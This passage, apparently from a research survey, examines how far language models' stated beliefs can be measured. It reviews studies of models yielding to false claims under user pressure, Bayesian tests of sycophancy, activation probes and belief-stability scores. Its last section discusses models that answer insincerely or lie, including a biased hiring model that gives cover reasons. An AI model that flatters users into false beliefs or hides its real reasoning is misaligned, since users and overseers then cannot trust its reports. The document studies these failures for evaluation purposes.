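Each of the 16 models capitulated in at least one conversation. The eight models tested in October 2025, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, usually did so within three to eight turns, and relational pressure was enough to make all of them capitulate. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, withstood the relational prompts and rejected the user's premises, but later gave way to arguments about their own ability to know things. Typically, the model first conceded that its confidence reflected only its training data, then applied that concession to the particular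 claim, and finally withdrew the claim.

These results show that capitulation can happen, but not how often. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a capitulation if it occurred in any run. If the runs are independent, a model that capitulates 10% of the time would be recorded as capitulating 41% of the time. Five runs without a capitulation are not strong evidence of firmness either, since a model that capitulates 45% of the time would still produce that result about once in 20 attempts. The temperature was 0, so the runs may have been near copies of each other, which would make them even less informative.

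The published record also doesn't distinguish endorsing a false claim from suspending judgement about it, though these are very different results in the categorical format. A model that endorses "2 + 2 = 5" has come to accept a claim that is true in no possible world, while one that suspends judgement has only stopped ruling some things out. The paper also gives two accounts of the procedure. In one, every conversation continued for 20 turns whatever the model answered, and in the other it stopped at the first capitulation. The difference matters because a model that gave in at turn 8 and returned to the truth at turn 9 would not seem to have changed its mind, and only the first procedure would record that return.

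### What a yielded answer shows

Suppose a model maintains for several turns that the Earth is round and then writes that it is flat. The model may have stopped believing that the Earth is round, or it may still believe this and be accommodating the user. Weak entrenchment would explain a change of belief but not accommodation, since the belief doesn't change when the model is only accommodating the user.

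Sokol and colleagues' description of the choice fits the theory of entrenchment. The model has its original belief, a new commitment such as "I can't verify my training data", and an inference from that commitment to rejecting the original belief. If the original belief were core, the model should drop the commitment or the inference instead. A sincere model that drops the original belief treats it as the least entrenched of the three.

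However, the three don't really conflict. A person can admit that they can't prove the Earth is round and still believe it. A model that thinks this admission forces it to give up the belief has reasoned badly, and its answer may reflect that bad reasoning more than how it orders its beliefs. Sokol and colleagues report that no model conceded the argument and kept the belief, though this was the obvious response.

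The experiment also didn't test less important beliefs for comparison. A model might hold its belief that the Earth is round more firmly than nearly all its other beliefs and still give it up under enough pressure. A tester could check this by running the same script on a minor fact, such as the population of a small town, and seeing which belief the model gives up sooner. Sokol and colleagues accept that their results don't show that core beliefs are as easy to dislodge as peripheral ones. They also didn't test people, who might play along or give in too.

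If an agent has credences, we can ask whether the conversation justified such a large change in them. To move from odds of 10,000 to 1 that the Earth is round to even odds, an agent would need evidence that is 10,000 times as likely if the Earth is flat as if it is round. Twenty independent messages would be enough, provided each was about 1.6 times as likely if the Earth is flat as if it is round. But these messages came from a single user who was trying to win an argument, and who would have written much the same things whether the Earth was flat or round. If the models' credences did fall to a half, conditionalization does not explain the drop.

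Accommodation is hard to rule out. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that a model marked as hypothetical, and they told the models not to merely play along. But some prompts also demanded a plain statement with no caveats, so a model that was playing along would have had to leave out the words that marked its answer as hypothetical. In one conversation, GPT-4o introduced its endorsement of the flat Earth with the words "let us walk together on this shared ground", then described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o could have been working out the consequences of a new belief or telling a story at the user's request.

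Further questions in the same conversation could help to separate them:

| Follow-up | If the model now believes the Earth is flat | If it is accommodating the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the shortest flight from Sydney to Santiago | It plans the route on a flat map | It plans the route on a globe |
| Say that the exercise is over and ask for a straight answer | It still says flat | It says round |
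| Ask what a geography teacher should tell a class tomorrow | It recommends flat | It recommends round |

A model that stays fully in role would give the answers in the middle column without believing them, and one that held a new belief weakly might switch back as soon as someone questioned it. Opening a new conversation wouldn't show whether the model was playing a role or had changed its belief, because it would start from the same weights and wouldn't include the argument.

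### Separating sycophancy from updating

In everyday use, a user's opinion can be good evidence. A model that becomes more confident after a user agrees with it may therefore be updating correctly, or it may be sycophantic, agreeing in order to please. Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish the two. Atwell and colleagues therefore asked models for the probability of a claim $X$ given some evidence $E$, using three versions of the prompt. The first mentioned nobody's opinion, the second added that a person with a common first name believes $X$, and the third added instead that the user believes $X$. The last two versions contain the same opinion from different sources, so Atwell and colleagues treat any further change in the probability from the second to the third as sycophancy.

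The questions were about how a partly shown conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether people in a given country would find it acceptable. The table shows the average shifts in log odds:

| Model | When another person believes $X$ | Further shift when the user believes $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
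| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

With natural logarithms, a log-odds shift of 1.163 moves a probability from 0.50 to 0.76, and a shift of 0.075 moves it only to 0.52. Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift therefore occurred when anyone expressed an opinion, while the small Llama models' answers shifted toward the user's opinion but not toward other people's. A test comparing only the first and last versions would have counted all of these shifts as sycophancy.

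The comparison can overstate sycophancy. A user who pastes in half of a conversation may know how it ended, whereas a stranger probably doesn't, so giving the user's opinion some extra weight can be reasonable. The comparison can also understate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues expected some even towards the other person's opinion, because a user who mentions only one opinion may share it.

Atwell and colleagues also checked whether a user's opinion moved the models' answers towards or away from what Bayes' theorem implies. For each question, they elicited the model's prior and likelihoods and used the theorem to calculate what its answer should have been. Suppose the calculated answer is 0.67. A model that says 0.75 without the user's opinion and 0.85 with it has moved further from the calculated answer, but one that goes from 0.55 to 0.65 has moved closer. The researchers found this pattern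 in their data, and they describe the second case as being right for the wrong reason.

Raising an answer that is already too high must increase its error, so only the size of the first result is informative. For these answers, the typical error rose by 0.213 for Llama 3.2 3B and by 0.032 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Over all cases, the user's opinion changed the typical error by less than 0.06 in either direction. The errors were already between about 0.20 and 0.45 before the user gave an opinion, so sycophancy was a small part of the models' incoherence on these questions.

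The standard also gives the user's opinion no weight, because the calculation includes only $E$. A model that sensibly treated that opinion as evidence would score worse than one that ignored it. A tester could fix this by asking the model how likely the user would be to hold this opinion if $X$ were true and if $X$ were false, and including both numbers in the calculation.

Atwell and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B on answers that fitted Bayes' theorem. The shift towards other people rose from roughly zero to 0.657, while the further shift towards the user fell from 1.163 to 0.120. The trained model was still easy to sway, though less so overall, and other people could now sway it nearly as much as the user could.

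Atwell and colleagues use "beliefs" to mean the probabilities a model reports, and they make no claim about its internal states. Their method can show that a reported probability changed more than the evidence justifies, but not whether an internal belief changed with it.

### Reading belief from activations

If testers have a model's weights, they can check its answers against a probe. The probe's only input is the model's internal states, so it has no access to the statement itself, and it is usually trained on labelled examples. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using a probe to judging from a brain scan whether someone believes the sentence they are reading.

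The labels are the weak point. Researchers set them according to the facts, so where the model is mistaken, they train the probe to predict the truth instead of what the model believes. They can also only label statements about settled questions. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody can label "string theory is the correct framework for understanding quantum gravity", although it would be interesting to know whether a model believes it. A probe trained on capitals and chemical elements must therefore generalise to unsettled questions, which matter most, and nobody can check whether it does. In Herrmann and Levinstein's tests, probes that had failed on negated sentences still failed after training on other negated sentences.

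Another kind of probe needs no labels and instead looks for a pattern in the activations that assigns coherent probabilities to statements, such as probabilities for a claim and its negation that add up to 1. This avoids training the probe on the researchers' opinions, but Herrmann and Levinstein object that far too many patterns are coherent. For example, the statements true in any possible world form a coherent set, even if the model has ruled that world out. A pattern that tracks what most Westerners believe may also be nearly coherent. Coherence can therefore eliminate some patterns but isn't enough to identify the model's beliefs among those that remain.

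### Scoring the stability of a belief

The stability scores that Dies and colleagues published in September 2026 come from a labelled probe with three classes. One true statement was that the city of Surat is in India, and one false statement was that Palembang is in the Dominican Republic. For the third class, "neither", a program invented names that a model should have no view about, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. The researchers trained the probe on 55% of the statements, used another 20% to turn its scores into probabilities, and kept the rest for testing. No city, medicine or word appeared in more than one of the three parts.

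They then calculated the stability of each belief, which is the share of other claims that leave it above the belief threshold, in three steps:

1. The probe sorts the test statements by their most probable class. "True" counts as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspended judgement.
2. The belief threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that count as beliefs.
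3. For each belief $P$ and each other statement $x$ that the model doesn't disbelieve, a second probe reads a sentence of the form "Given $x$, $P$" and estimates the probability that it is true.

For statements about cities, Qwen2.5-72B had 627 beliefs and 586 suspended judgements, so the researchers tested each belief against the 1,212 other statements. Average stability for cities was typically 0.88, which would mean that a belief survived about 1,070 of those tests. The typical average was 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines.

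The same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their probability across models. The correlation was positive in 99% of model pairs but modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that some of this correlation could come from the wording of the statements or from using the same kind of probe on every model.

The simulated user's objections were mild, such as "I'm not convinced" and a request to think again. The less stable beliefs moved more in 83.3% of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the differences were small. The median difference was 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words, so the probability of the model's original answer typically moved by one to three percentage points more per objection when the belief was less stable. In one of the 12 combinations whose 95% interval excluded zero, the more stable beliefs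 moved more. The 36 combinations are also not independent, because all the models were given the same statements and several models belong to the same family.

### What the stability score measures

The threshold is low for something called a belief. With three classes, "true" can be the most probable with a probability just over a third, so the threshold can be almost that low. In practice it ranged from 0.357, for Mistral 7B on medicines, to 0.557, for a larger Mistral model on cities. At a threshold of 0.357, a belief can count as surviving even when the probe gives "true" a probability of 0.40 and "false" 0.55. The threshold also depends on the weakest of more than 600 beliefs. One borderline statement can lower it and raise the score of every other belief, which makes scores hard to compare between models.

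A more serious doubt concerns the sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$". Most pairs of statements are unrelated, and an agent with coherent credences would not change its probability that Surat is in India after learning an irrelevant fact about another city. Nearly all of such an agent's beliefs should therefore pass nearly all the tests, but the average belief about medicines failed more than a quarter of them.

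The training labels for the second probe may explain part of this. Dies and colleagues took them from a truth table, which gives the sentence the same label as $P$ if $x$ is labelled "true" or "neither", and the label "neither" if $x$ is labelled "false". The labels never depend on whether $x$ is evidence for or against $P$. A low reading may therefore mean that the probe treats $x$ as possibly false, or is inaccurate on long sentences, rather than that $x$ undermines the belief. The score could still predict behaviour in that case, but it probably wouldn't measure stability in Leitgeb's sense.

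Dies and colleagues also calculated the conditional probabilities from the model's activations for "$x$ and $P$". This ranked the beliefs similarly, but the scores clustered near 1. They conclude that the order of the scores is more trustworthy than their size. With a simpler probe, which compares the average activations of each class, the scores were less consistently linked to behaviour. They also warn that a high score is not necessarily good, because a false belief that no counterevidence changes is also perfectly stable.

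None of this is possible for a closed model. The 12 models in the study came out between February 2024 and March 2025 and have at most about 73 billion parameters. Even the behavioural half of the experiment used token probabilities, so someone with access only to text would have to use answer frequencies instead. To measure a difference of 0.02 between two frequencies near 0.9 with a standard error of 0.01, they would need 1,800 calls for each frequency. Averaging over many pairs of beliefs would reduce the number of calls per belief, but each belief would still need more than a few.

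Sokol and colleagues suggest checking whether the internal representation of a claim changes when a model gives in during one of their long arguments, but probes can't yet settle whether the model's belief has changed. Dies and colleagues trained their probes on single statements with no conversation around them, and Lampinen and colleagues found that the direction that separates true from false answers can reverse for some topics during a conversation. If a probe's reading flipped just as a model agreed that the Earth is flat, the belief might have changed, or the probe might have stopped working.

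### Models that answer insincerely

If a model can lie, its answers don't establish what it believes, as Hofweber and colleagues concede when they limit their account to revealed belief. Consistency tests offer little protection, because a model that believes the bakery is closed could answer every question as if it were open. It would say that the lights are on, revise correctly on hearing that they are off, and give probabilities that add up to 1. Its answers would fit a non-empty set of worlds, a plausibility ordering and a set of credences, but these would describe an imaginary believer who thinks the bakery is open. Repeating the questions would only give a more precise measurement of the imaginary believer's views. The model's choices could expose the lie if it acted on its real beliefs, but not if it also chose as the imaginary believer would.

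A model can be insincere without scheming. An operator's system prompt might tell a shop's chatbot never to admit that a product is out of stock, and the chatbot might then tell every customer that it is in stock, however they word the question. The flat-Earth answers are another mild case if accommodation explains them.

Accuracy on known facts doesn't rule out lying either, because a model can be truthful about capital cities and still lie about another subject. This is one reason researchers want to read beliefs from activations. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job applicants and gives acceptable reasons for its recommendations, but actually bases them on race or gender. A probe might catch this, but researchers have to train it on questions where they know the answer and the model has no motive to deceive, then trust it on questions where they don't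 know the answer and the model does have a motive.

A study of honesty should first examine the cases where the probe and the model's answer disagree. Dies and colleagues left these out of their main comparison of behaviour, keeping only pairs of beliefs where the model's first answer matched the probe's reading of both. That suited their purpose, which was to follow beliefs that the model also expressed. A disagreement alone wouldn't show that the model lied, because it might have misread the question or the probe might be wrong. Researchers could test this further by changing the activations that the probe reads. If the model's advice and actions changed while its answer to the direct question stayed the same, that would be evidence that the model uses one belief and reports another.
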